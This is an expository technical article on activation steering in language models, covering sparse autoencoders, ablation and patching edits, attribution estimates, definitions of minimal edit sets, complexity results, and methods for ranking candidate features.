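# Selecting minimal sets of internal features to edit jointly for steering language model behaviour

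## How a language model's internal activations are read and edited

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing some of its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for every text it processes. The weights, which were set in training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models switch language, change tone, and become more or less likely to refuse a request. Most early methods shifted thousands of activations together. Newer work looks for a minimal set, meaning a few features, neurons or attention heads that, when edited jointly, bring the behaviour to a stated target and disturb little else. Most of the tools for finding such sets come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

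### One prompt through the model

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Seattle". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. From then on every token position keeps a running vector of that length. This running vector is the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers (28 to 36 of them in the three models that Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, steered), and each layer adds to it without overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

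h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once the layer's attention part has written to it but before the MLP part has. Follow the sum back to the start and the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. This is what makes editing practical, since one can alter a single contribution and leave the others standing. The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part reads it. For a fixed input that is close to harmless, but an edit changes the stream, and so it changes the scale factor a little too.

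The attention part moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At the final token, "of", each head compares a query vector computed there with a key vector at each position up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a projection of the result to the stream at "of". If most of the weight falls on "Needle", the head carries over whatever earlier layers had stored at that word.

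The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result back down to the stream's width. Each coordinate of the longer vector is a neuron. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes a neuron's contribution to the stream as its activation times a fixed row of the output matrix. The contribution therefore always lies along the same line and varies only in size and sign, whereas a head's contribution can change direction from one prompt to the next. Ernst and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of a head's output before it is projected into the stream, so their neuron counts are not directly comparable with counts of MLP neurons.

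*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" in the prompt, which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored one internal activation at a time to its value from the run without noise. The probability recovered most when they restored MLP outputs in early layers at the landmark's name or attention outputs in late layers at the final token. The model apparently looks up the fact at the name and then moves it to the end of the sentence.

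At that last position, the model multiplies the final stream vector by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions. In d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent each concept with its own direction, and the interference between concepts stays tolerable as long as few are present at once. Each neuron then contributes to many directions. Superposition remains a hypothesis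 for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every concept to have its own.

If superposition does hold, anyone who reads an activation coordinate by coordinate is reading along the wrong axes, and this was the reason for building sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network attached to one location in a frozen model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the form that Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, give, an encoder turns the activation h into a list of non-negative feature values z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

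ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here b is a constant bias vector, d₁ to d_m are the learned directions, and each direction, together with its value, is called a feature. Some authors use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure, including a curved one, that corresponds to a concept.

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. It usually also fixes every direction at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its values and lengthening its directions to match, without making the code sparser. According to Zhang and colleagues, dictionaries typically have 16 to 128 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Each dictionary that Tan and colleagues used has 131,072 features and covers a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT.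 The features have no labels, so people or other language models infer each feature's meaning from the texts on which its value is high.

An invented case with two dimensions and three features shows the arithmetic. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with bias b = (0.5, 0). Suppose that at some layer of the Space Needle prompt h = (2.3, 2.5), and that the encoder returns z = (0, 0, 3). The reconstruction is then

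ĥ = (0.5, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 2.4)

which misses the second coordinate by 0.1. Suppose further that texts about Seattle are what drives feature 3. Both coordinates of h are high, and neither on its own would have pointed to Seattle. The 0.1 matters as well: whoever swaps h for ĥ has already changed the model slightly, before making any deliberate edit. It is safer to add only the intended change in a feature's value and to leave the unexplained remainder of h where it was.

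### The edits

An edit changes a chosen activation at a chosen layer and token position. The model runs normally up to that point, then continues with the new value. The table shows six edits applied to h = (2.3, 2.5).

| Edit | Rule | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | h + αd₃, with strength α = 2 | (3.5, 4.1) |
| Clamping a feature | Set z₃ to 5 by adding (5 − 3)d₃ | (3.5, 4.1) |
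| Zero ablation | Replace h with zeros | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | Replace h with its average over a reference set of prompts | (1.1, 0.9) |
| Resampling | Replace h with its value on a randomly drawn prompt | (0.2, 1.7) |
| Patching | Replace h with its value on a chosen prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of" | (−0.4, 1.2) |

Adding and clamping give the same result here only because z₃ is 3. Adding moves the activation by 2 units along d₃ on every prompt. Clamping sets a target value for the feature, so the size of the move depends on the prompt. It is 5 units where z₃ is 0 and zero where z₃ is already 5. Encoding the edited activation again may not return exactly 5, because the encoder is not an exact inverse of the decoder. Clamping z₃ to 0 switches the feature off and gives (0.5, 0.1), the bias plus the remainder.

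The replacement edits work just as well on a single neuron or the output of a single head. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tang and colleagues set the neurons that were selectively active on Chinese to zero, and the model switched its output to English. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since nothing makes it the neutral state of a component. In the toy case, for example, an activation with no active features sits at (0.5, 0). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues for mean ablation and resampling instead. Both keep the model closer to its usual range of activations and remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt asks in English for the city of some landmark, the edit removes the identity of the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of answer.

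Papers use the term "resample ablation" inconsistently. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses it for an independent random draw and calls the use of a matched partner prompt "counterfactual ablation", whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for the matched case. The difference matters because the choice of source prompt determines which components patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between the two finds components that distinguish them but misses any that only register a political leader. Similarly, patching from the Colosseum to the Space Needle will not reveal the components that determine that the answer should be a city.

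### Measuring an edit's effect, and estimating it

Comparing edits requires a readout, a number that measures the behaviour. The most common is the logit margin (or logit difference), which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. For example, if the logits are 14.0 for "Seattle" and 9.5 for "Rome", the margin is 4.5. A difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so "Seattle" is e^4.5, or about 90, times as probable as "Rome". Unlike a single logit, the margin stays the same when an edit raises every logit equally, as it should, because such an edit changes no probabilities. For a related reason, Ernst and colleagues avoid the raw logit as a training target and use cross-entropy, which discourages edits that inflate many logits at once. The margin only compares two answers, so a third, such as "Portland", could overtake both without changing it.

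Patching experiments often rescale the readout. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) divides the gain from a patch by the gap between the two prompts. Suppose the Colosseum prompt has a margin of −3.5 and the Space Needle prompt has a margin of 4.5, a gap of 8 points. If copying one activation from the Space Needle run into the Colosseum run raises the margin to 0.5, the patch has recovered 4 of the 8 points, or half. The paper also clips the score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that lowers the margin scores 0, the same as one that has no effect.

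Measuring effects in this way takes a separate run of the model for every edit on every prompt, which becomes hopeless with millions of possible edits. The standard shortcut is a first-order estimate. Write any edit as a change δ added to the activation, and let ∇M be the gradient of the margin M, meaning the rate at which M changes as each coordinate of h changes. Then

effect on M ≈ ∇M · δ

Suppose ∇M = (1.0, 0.5) in the running example. Adding 2d₃ gives δ = (1.2, 1.6), so the estimated change in the margin is 1.0 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 2.0, which would raise it from 4.5 to 6.5. The same gradient can be used to estimate every other row of the table. When δ comes from a second prompt, the method is called attribution patching. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all components on a pair of prompts (*AtP*, 2024).

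The estimate extrapolates linearly from the unedited activation, but the model's actual response is nonlinear. If the edited model had a margin of 5.7, the true effect would be 1.2 and the estimate would be 0.8 too high. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes large errors to this curvature. An early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), found that estimated and measured effects of connections between components correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27), and that the estimates were too large by a factor of about two. The formula also does not account for other edits made at the same time.

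### From one dense vector to a few chosen points

The classic steering method requires no such selection. It runs the model on prompts that show a behaviour and on prompts that show its opposite, averages the residual stream at one layer over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a steering vector, which is added to the stream at that layer with a single strength α. The vector is dense, meaning that nearly all of its coordinates are nonzero. Using SAE features does not by itself make it sparse. The recipe that Zhang and colleagues give picks the features that are more active on the first group and sums their directions, weighted by the difference in activity. The result is still a single vector at one layer, and it is still dense when measured in neurons. Researchers still disagree about whether features or neurons are the better unit.

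Later work spread the edit out and thinned it. Yin and colleagues trained offsets for selected attention heads, and Feng and colleagues restricted steering to a subset of neurons. Ernst and colleagues went further, with between 1 and 64 neurons scattered across layers, under 0.1% of those available. That was typically enough to make a model perform a task such as English–French translation with no examples in the prompt, and it outperformed a dense vector built for the same purpose. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, writes the general case as

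h_s ← h_s + Σ β_v u_v

at every site s in the model, where the sum runs over the directions u_v available at that site and β_v is the strength given to each. A sparse edit is one in which all but a few of the β_v are zero.

The most obvious reason to edit only a few neurons is that people can inspect them. Someone can check what else each of twenty neurons does, but nobody can do this for every coordinate of a dense vector. Editing fewer neurons may plausibly also cause fewer side effects, though this is far from guaranteed. A polysemantic neuron represents several concepts, so editing it can affect all of them. A large change to one activation can also do more damage than slight changes to a thousand, which is why Zhang limits the number of edits and their total squared size separately.

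The last reason is scientific. If a few edits are enough to produce a behaviour, that is some evidence, though weaker than it looks, that the model's own computation of the behaviour passes through the edited places. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. A single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but that does not make it the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

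## Defining the target behaviour, the side effects and the minimal set

Whether a set of edits is minimal depends on what counts as a set that works. Zhang states this problem unusually fully for language models, specifying which prompts to change, the target readout for each, which prompts to leave alone, which edits are available, how large they can be, and how much error is acceptable.

### The target

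A target set pairs each prompt x_i with a desired readout τ_i. If the unedited model gives the readout b(x_i), the required change is

q_i = τ_i − b(x_i)

and q lists these changes over all target prompts. Suppose someone wants the model to place Roman landmarks in Seattle. The Colosseum prompt starts at a margin of −3.5, and the Space Needle's margin of 4.5 can serve as the target, so q₁ = 8. Let a second prompt, about the Pantheon, start at −1.5, so that q₂ = 6. Write β for the list of edit strengths and F(β) for the changes that the edit actually produces. If F(β) = (6, 9), the relative error is

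‖q − F(β)‖ / ‖q‖ = √(2² + 3²) / √(8² + 6²) = 3.61 / 10 = 0.36

The average margin rose by 7.5, close to the 7 needed. The relative error shows a much worse result, because it counts both the overshoot on the Pantheon and the shortfall on the Colosseum as errors instead of letting one offset the other.

The readout can be several numbers, such as the logits of all four options, which Zhang also uses for multiple-choice questions. It may also be a poor proxy for the behaviour. For refusal, Zhang takes the average log-probability of five opening words (I, Sorry, Unfortunately, Cannot, Can) and subtracts the average for five others (Sure, Of, Here, Let, Certainly). A model about to write "I can help with that" would score as refusing. Zhang acknowledges that this readout measures word choice and not the safety of the finished answer. A search for a minimal edit will find the smallest edit that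 shifts this score, whether or not it changes how often the model refuses.

### The side effects

The preservation set contains other prompts, none of them in the target set, on which the model should carry on as before. Zhang usually compares the next-token probabilities p of the unedited model with the probabilities p_β of the edited one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L_off(β) = average over preservation prompts of Σ_t p(t) ln [p(t) / p_β(t)]

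The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the edited model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Zhang's reference limit of 0.001 is strict. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, the edit may shift them only to about 52% and 48%.

However, an edit can meet a limit on the average change while affecting one prompt much more than the rest. Over 32 prompts, the size of Zhang's preservation panel, the same limit would let the probabilities on one prompt shift from 50–50 to about 62–38 if the other 31 did not change. Zhang also reports a stricter rule under which every prompt must meet the limit. Both rules measure only the next token on the listed prompts, so an edit could pass and still disrupt an answer several words later.

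### Candidates, count and energy

Each candidate in the library has a site, a direction and a cost. The site specifies a layer, a component, a token position (or a rule for picking one) and the part of the activation to change. The direction can be pair-specific or fixed. A pair-specific direction is the activation on a partner prompt minus the activation on the prompt being edited. A fixed direction is the average of such differences over a set of fitting prompts, applied unchanged everywhere. A pair-specific direction contains information about the answer wanted on the prompt being edited. It also requires a partner for every preservation prompt, and Zhang made these partners for the multiple-choice panel by swapping answer options.

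Each candidate's cost c_v is at least 1, and an experimenter can set it higher for editing a whole layer's output than for editing one feature. The total cost of an edit is the sum of c_v over the candidates with nonzero strength. If every cost is 1, the total is the number of candidates edited, which is the size of the support.

Energy measures how far the edit moves the activations:

E(β) = average over prompts of Σ_s ‖Σ_v β_v u_v(x)‖²

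The energy is the squared length of the summed edits at each site, added up over sites and averaged over the target and preservation prompts together. Sparsity and energy trade off, so minimising only the number of edits tends to produce large ones. Suppose the candidates are at separate sites, each has a direction of length one and raises the margin by 1 per unit of strength, and their effects add. One candidate can then raise the margin by 10 at strength 10, with an energy of 100. Ten candidates at strength 1 achieve the same increase with an energy of 10, and a hundred at strength 0.1 do so with an energy of 1.

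The combined energy of edits at the same site also depends on how the edits align. With the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, adding 2d₁ + 2d₃ at one site has an energy of 12.8, because the two directions partly align, while adding 2d₁ − 2d₃ has an energy of 3.2. At separate sites, either choice would have an energy of 8. The edit count is two in every case. Energy is also measured in squared activation units, so a limit such as 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of activations at the chosen sites.

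### The acceptance test

Zhang accepts an edit if it meets three conditions at once:

‖q − F(β)‖ / (‖q‖ + ξ) ≤ ε

L_off(β) ≤ δ

E(β) ≤ κ

These conditions bound the target error, the off-target change and the energy. The tiny constant ξ prevents division by zero. The reference tolerances are ε = 0.4, δ = 0.001 and κ = 2, so the Seattle edit, with a target error of 0.36, would pass the target condition. Every quantity on the left-hand side must come from running the edited model, not from a first-order estimate.

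Among the edits that pass, Zhang looks for the one that minimises

total cost + λ_E E(β)

where λ_E ≥ 0 says how much energy matters relative to cost. If λ_E is large, the winner may use an extra candidate to save energy, and it is then no longer the smallest set. With unit costs this cannot happen as long as λ_E κ is below 1, since no accepted edit has more than κ of energy to save. A second version fixes the budget first. It allows a total cost of at most k and energy of at most κ, and then minimises a weighted sum of target error, off-target change and energy. The two versions generally have different solutions: the second always returns its best attempt, even if that attempt would fail the acceptance test.

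The full test is so far more a goal than a description of practice. Zhang's multiple-choice and refusal experiments fitted the target without a separate energy limit or a penalty for off-target change. Zhang studied four behaviours and reports no edit for any of them that meets both the target tolerance and the off-target limit on a separate panel. It is therefore still unknown whether small sets can pass all three conditions on a realistic task.

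### Subset-minimal and minimum-size sets

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its output when the experimenter fixes or replaces the activations of all the other parts. Their definitions need only a yes-or-no test on sets, so they also apply to edits.

Their toy network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components, which compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR). The network outputs the XOR of all six. Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, v₆ is always 0, and the output is x₂. A set of components works if the XOR of its members alone is also x₂ on every input.

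| Grade | Requirement, for a set that works | Example | Order of the number of tests, for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a member whose removal breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | log n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any members, singly or together, breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | n, if the test is monotone |
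| Minimum-size | No working set has fewer members | {v₁} | Exponential in the worst case |

In the set {v₁, v₂, v₃}, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other. Removing only one of them breaks the set, but removing both leaves v₁, which works. The same can happen in steering when two edits push the margin in opposite directions, so each looks indispensable while the other is present.

This problem does not arise if the test is monotone, meaning that adding members to a working set never stops it working. If removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves a working set, then putting v₃ back also leaves a working set, so v₂ could have been removed on its own. A single pass through the components that drops each one whose removal leaves a working set therefore ends at a subset-minimal set, though not necessarily a minimum-size one. The order in which the pass tries the components can determine which set remains.

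The test for a steering edit is monotone if adding features to a working set never makes it fail. Whether this holds depends on how the strengths are chosen. If a set counts as working whenever some strengths on its members pass, the test is monotone, because a new member can always have strength zero. If the strengths are fixed in advance, the test may not be monotone, because a new member can make the edit overshoot the target or damage behaviour on the preservation prompts. In practice, searches refit the strengths for every set with an imperfect method, so a larger set may fail only because the fit was poor.

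### Sets that produce a behaviour and sets that block it

Suppose that, of three candidates, editing either {1, 2} or {1, 3} produces the target behaviour, but editing any smaller set does not. Candidate 1 might be a head that both routes need, while 2 and 3 are features that can substitute for each other. An opponent could make the behaviour unattainable by forbidding edits to candidate 1, which both working sets contain, or to both 2 and 3. Forbidding only 2 is not enough, since {1, 3} remains.

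Both {1} and {2, 3} are therefore blocking sets, and both are subset-minimal, since unblocking either 2 or 3 in the second set reopens a route. Only {1} is of minimum size. Checking {2, 3} member by member would confirm that it is subset-minimal but would not reveal the smaller set {1}.

Producing sets and blocking sets determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The smallest sets that hit both {1} and {2, 3} are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the smallest producing sets. The smallest set that hits both {1, 2} and {1, 3} is {1}, which is the smallest blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that this relationship holds for any monotone test.

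A producing set must hit every blocking set, since otherwise it would still be available when that blocking set was forbidden, and by definition no producing set is. Conversely, suppose S hits every blocking set. The candidates outside S cannot form a blocking set, because S does not hit them. So some producing set remains when those candidates are forbidden, and it lies inside S. By monotonicity, S also produces the behaviour. Without monotonicity this last step fails, and a set can hit every blocking set without producing the behaviour.

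This is useful because small blocking sets are often easier to find than the smallest producing set. The search forbids single candidates, then pairs, then triples, and records which ones make the behaviour unattainable when forbidden. The minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far gives a lower bound on the size of any producing set. If that hitting set passes the test, it is provably a producing set of minimum size. In the example, searching single candidates finds only {1}, whose hitting set {1} does not work. Searching pairs adds {2, 3}, the hitting set becomes {1, 2} or {1, 3}, and the search ends. Hadad and colleagues ran this procedure on small image classifiers, with blocking sets of up to three components, but have not tried it on a language model. No circuit they found was smaller than the bound, and some of their greedy circuits matched it.

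A blocking set in this sense is a set of places that the experimenter is not allowed to edit. Switching those places off in the unedited model would not necessarily remove a behaviour that the model already shows. Removing an existing behaviour is a separate problem, in which the target is "behaviour absent" and the edits are ablations, and it has its own producing and blocking sets.

### What minimality is relative to

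A claim that a set is minimal always carries four qualifications, and the library of candidates is the one most easily forgotten. If two directions at one site always appear together with the same relative strengths, the experimenter can enter their weighted sum as a single candidate, which turns a set of two into a set of one without changing the model. A dense steering vector is the extreme case, because it moves thousands of coordinates but counts as one candidate, while an edit to 64 neurons counts as 64. Costs could correct for this, but in Zhang's formulation the experimenter chooses their values.

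The minimal set depends just as much on the type of edit. Ablation can only remove what a site contributes on a given prompt, while addition can push an activation beyond its normal range. Adding one direction may therefore produce a behaviour that no set of ablations can.

Lowering the threshold ε to 0.3 makes the Seattle edit fail, so it needs stronger or additional members. Changing the prompts has a less predictable effect. Zhang's target error pools all prompts, so adding an easy one can make a failing edit pass. For example, if we add a third landmark with a required change of 8 that the Seattle edit achieves exactly, the combined error drops from 0.36 to 0.28 and the same edit passes at 0.3. If every prompt had to pass separately, adding prompts could not reduce the minimum size.

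Hadad and colleagues measured the effect of a broader test using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Circuits that passed on sampled inputs averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed within the tolerance under every small perturbation of those inputs. Circuits found by a search that required proof for all such perturbations averaged 15.8 neurons, so the smaller circuits were in effect minimal for the sample. The proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for sampling, and current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

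### Why nobody can simply try every set

One dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 1.3 × 10²⁹ sets of eight. Testing them all at a million sets per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years, and each test would involve fitting eight strengths and running the model on every prompt. Zhang's smaller library for a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small has 576 combinations of attention head and token position, which still gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ sets of eight.

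Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm will always avoid this explosion, but the existing theorems concern related problems. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) studied networks of on–off neurons with loops, as a model of circuits in animal brains. Following Ramaswamy's definitions, they call a set of neurons degenerate (a producing set) if it preserves the behaviour when the experimenter silences all other neurons, and vital (a blocking set) if it shares at least one neuron with every degenerate set. They proved that finding a minimum-size degenerate set is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Even finding a subset-minimal one is PSPACE-hard, as is approximating the minimum size to within a factor proportional to log n, where n is the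 size of the circuit.

The difficulty in Sharma and Srivastava's proof comes from loops. A small looping network can run through an enormous number of states before its output neuron fires, so even predicting whether it will ever fire is PSPACE-complete. A transformer computing one next token has no loops, so a single forward pass shows the edit's effect. Sharma and Srivastava point out that simulating a loop-free circuit is easy. Their theorem therefore does not apply to edits judged on the next token.

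Choosing the subset can be hard even without loops. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, considered a loop-free Boolean circuit with d input bits. They asked for the smallest set of bits that, when kept fixed while the rest are randomised, preserves the output with probability at least δ. Deciding whether some set of at most k bits meets this condition is NP^PP-complete when ½ ≤ δ < 1. The difficulty comes from both the number of possible subsets and the exact calculation of the probability for each one. Sampling can replace the exact calculation if borderline cases do not matter, but searching the subsets is still hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0. Returning all d bits is always within a factor of d, so the theorem rules out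 any fast method with a guarantee much better than returning everything.

Boolean circuits are special cases of neural networks, so this result is more relevant to transformers than the one on looping circuits. However, it concerns which inputs to keep, not which internal activations to change or by how much. A similar result for internal edits seems likely, but it does not follow from the theorem.

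Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, use a more demanding definition. They consider a system reverse engineered only if someone can write a program of limited length that takes any desired behaviour from an agreed list and returns the smallest set of interventions that produces it, or reports that no set within a given size limit exists. An intervention replaces the function that one node computes at one moment. The length limit rules out a lookup table of every possible intervention. By this standard, finding one small edit by brute-force search shows very little understanding, whereas Zhang's test would accept the edit however it was found.

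Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can produce such a program for every system whose nodes can hold infinitely many different values. If one existed, it could be used to check whether zero interventions suffice, and so to decide whether an arbitrary computer program already has a given behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this in general. If each node can hold only finitely many values, as with activations stored at finite precision, the systems reduce to finite automata and the argument no longer applies. Gurushankar and Grover solve a few toy systems by hand, including a network that computes a Fourier transform, where they can identify the single node to change from the regular wiring.

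All these theorems describe the worst case over circuits that include deliberately difficult ones. Training is not designed to produce such circuits, and a heuristic only has to work on the model at hand. Hitting-set problems are themselves NP-complete, yet Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers often handle them efficiently. Checking an edit is also much easier than searching for one. Given eight features and their strengths, a modest number of forward passes shows whether the edit passes. If the test is monotone, 16,384 such checks are enough to reach a subset-minimal set. The hardness results cast doubt on a general guarantee that no smaller set exists, but finding a small set that works may be quite feasible. Cutting the library from 16,384 candidates to 200 makes it much more so, by reducing the number of eight-member sets from 1.3 × 10²⁹ to 5.5 × 10¹³.

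## Choosing which features, neurons or attention heads are candidates

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that often appears in steering experiments, has 26 layers and several hundred thousand places where an edit could go. The count depends on the unit:

| Unit | Number in Gemma-2-2B | Direction of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, 16,384 per layer | 425,984 | Learned by the SAE |
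| MLP neurons | 239,616 | A row of the MLP's output matrix |
| Attention-head coordinates | 53,248 | A row of the head's output matrix |
| Whole attention heads | 208 | None until someone computes one from prompts |

Whole heads are the easiest to search, because one can run the edited model for all 208 of them and even for all 21,528 pairs. But a head can carry several facts about a landmark, and replacing its output changes all of them. Head coordinates allow finer edits, and Ernst and colleagues needed at most 64. However, the axes inside a head are arbitrary. The averaged value vector is projected linearly into the residual stream, so one could rotate its coordinates, reverse the rotation in the projection, and get a model with identical outputs. An edit to one coordinate in the original model might then require editing many in the rotated one.

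The basis of MLP neurons is not arbitrary in this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Editing neurons also requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error. The argument for SAE features is that a concept can be spread over many neurons, through superposition, and editing one learned direction can change it. However, each edited layer needs an SAE, and two training runs can produce different dictionaries.

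At an assumed 100 forward passes a second, editing each of Gemma's 425,984 features in turn at a single strength would take 71 minutes on one prompt and 38 hours on 32. It therefore makes sense to rank all the features by a score that takes less compute, measure the effect of editing the top few thousand, and keep perhaps 200. The initial ranking eliminates most features, and any useful feature it ranks too low is never measured.

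### Scores based on when a candidate is active

The simplest score compares positive prompts, which show the behaviour, with negative prompts, which do not. If mᵢ⁺ and mᵢ⁻ are feature i's average values on the two groups, then

contrastᵢ = mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻

A few extreme values can dominate an average. Suppose feature A has the value 50 on 10% of the positive prompts, feature B has the value 4 on 90% of them, and both are zero on all other prompts, including the negative ones. A's average over the positive prompts is 5.0 and B's is 3.6. Scoring each feature by the fraction of positive prompts on which it is active reverses the order, with 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

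Sparse Activation Steering (Bayat et al., 2025) combines the two kinds of information. For each group of prompts, it keeps the features that are active on at least a fraction τ of the prompts and averages their nonzero values. It then deletes the features kept in both groups and subtracts the remaining negative averages from the positive ones. With τ = 0.5, B stays with a weight of 4 and A drops out. The deletion removes features that only reflect the prompts' shared format, but it also removes any feature that is active in both groups at different levels, such as 2 on the negative prompts and 9 on the positive ones. Such a feature might be the most useful.

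The negative prompts matter as much as the formula. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied small chat models that answer open-ended personal questions, such as what fascinates them, in a narrow and repetitive vocabulary. They sorted the answers into pool A (answers to such questions that used the vocabulary), pool B (answers to the same questions that did not) and pool C (answers to practical requests, such as recipes). Their score is

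sᵢ = ½ [Z(m_A − m_B)ᵢ + Z(m_A − m_C)ᵢ]

where m is the list of average feature values in a pool, and Z subtracts the mean over all features and divides by the standard deviation. Comparing A with C alone would also favour features that respond to the question, whatever the model answers. The comparison with B counteracts this, but only partly, since the score is an average. A feature with standardised differences of 0 and 10 gets the same 5 as a feature with 5 and 5.

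CorrSteer, a method that Cho and colleagues published in 2025, uses the model's own successes and failures instead of contrasting prompts. It records each feature's value zᵢ while the model generates its answers and correlates it with success:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / (σ(zᵢ) σ(y))

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ is the standard deviation. Reading the features during generation is sensible because the edit will also act then. But a feature can correlate with correct answers without helping to produce them. For example, if the model correctly answers 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones, a feature that is active on exactly the easy questions has a correlation of 0.61 with success, yet amplifying it would not help the model answer the hard ones.

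*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four such rankings on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B: difference in average value, difference in frequency, the overlap of those two, and mutual information, which can also pick up nonlinear relationships. The tasks were changing sentiment, reducing toxicity, and choosing between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge when the two conflict. Taking more features from the top of the list improved steering at first, then stopped helping or made it worse. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. They made 32 such draws, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

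They attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad concept among several similar features. Some of the pieces respond strongly to the fitting prompts and rank high, while others rank low but may steer about as well. Their remedy, published in August 2026, starts from a pool somewhat larger than the k features wanted. It goes down the ranking, adding each feature to a core set together with its nearest neighbours in the pool, until it has k features. Nearness is the cosine similarity between the features' directions. A neighbour j then enters the steering vector with a reduced weight:

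m′ⱼ = mⱼ × max over core features i of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, d₁ and d₃ have a cosine of 0.6. If feature 3 were added as a neighbour of feature 1 and had an average value of 3, its weight would be 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points, with a modest average of 1.4. The method cannot recover a feature outside the pool, however similar its direction, and it is designed to improve a large set rather than find a smaller one. For a minimal edit, the same similarity measure may be more useful for merging near-duplicates into one candidate before the search begins, so that much of the search is not spent choosing between interchangeable features.

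### Scores based on the gradient

The first-order estimate described earlier becomes a score for a single candidate when the edit is one unit of its direction dᵢ:

gᵢ = ∇M · dᵢ

With the gradient (1.0, 0.5) and the three directions from the earlier example, the scores are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0. A common variant multiplies gᵢ by the feature's current value to estimate how much the feature contributes to the margin now. The feature values were (0, 0, 3), so the products are 0, 0 and 3. Feature 1 now ties for last, even though adding it should raise the margin as much as adding feature 3. The product is the right score for finding features to switch off, but it is a poor score for finding features to add because it is zero for every inactive feature.

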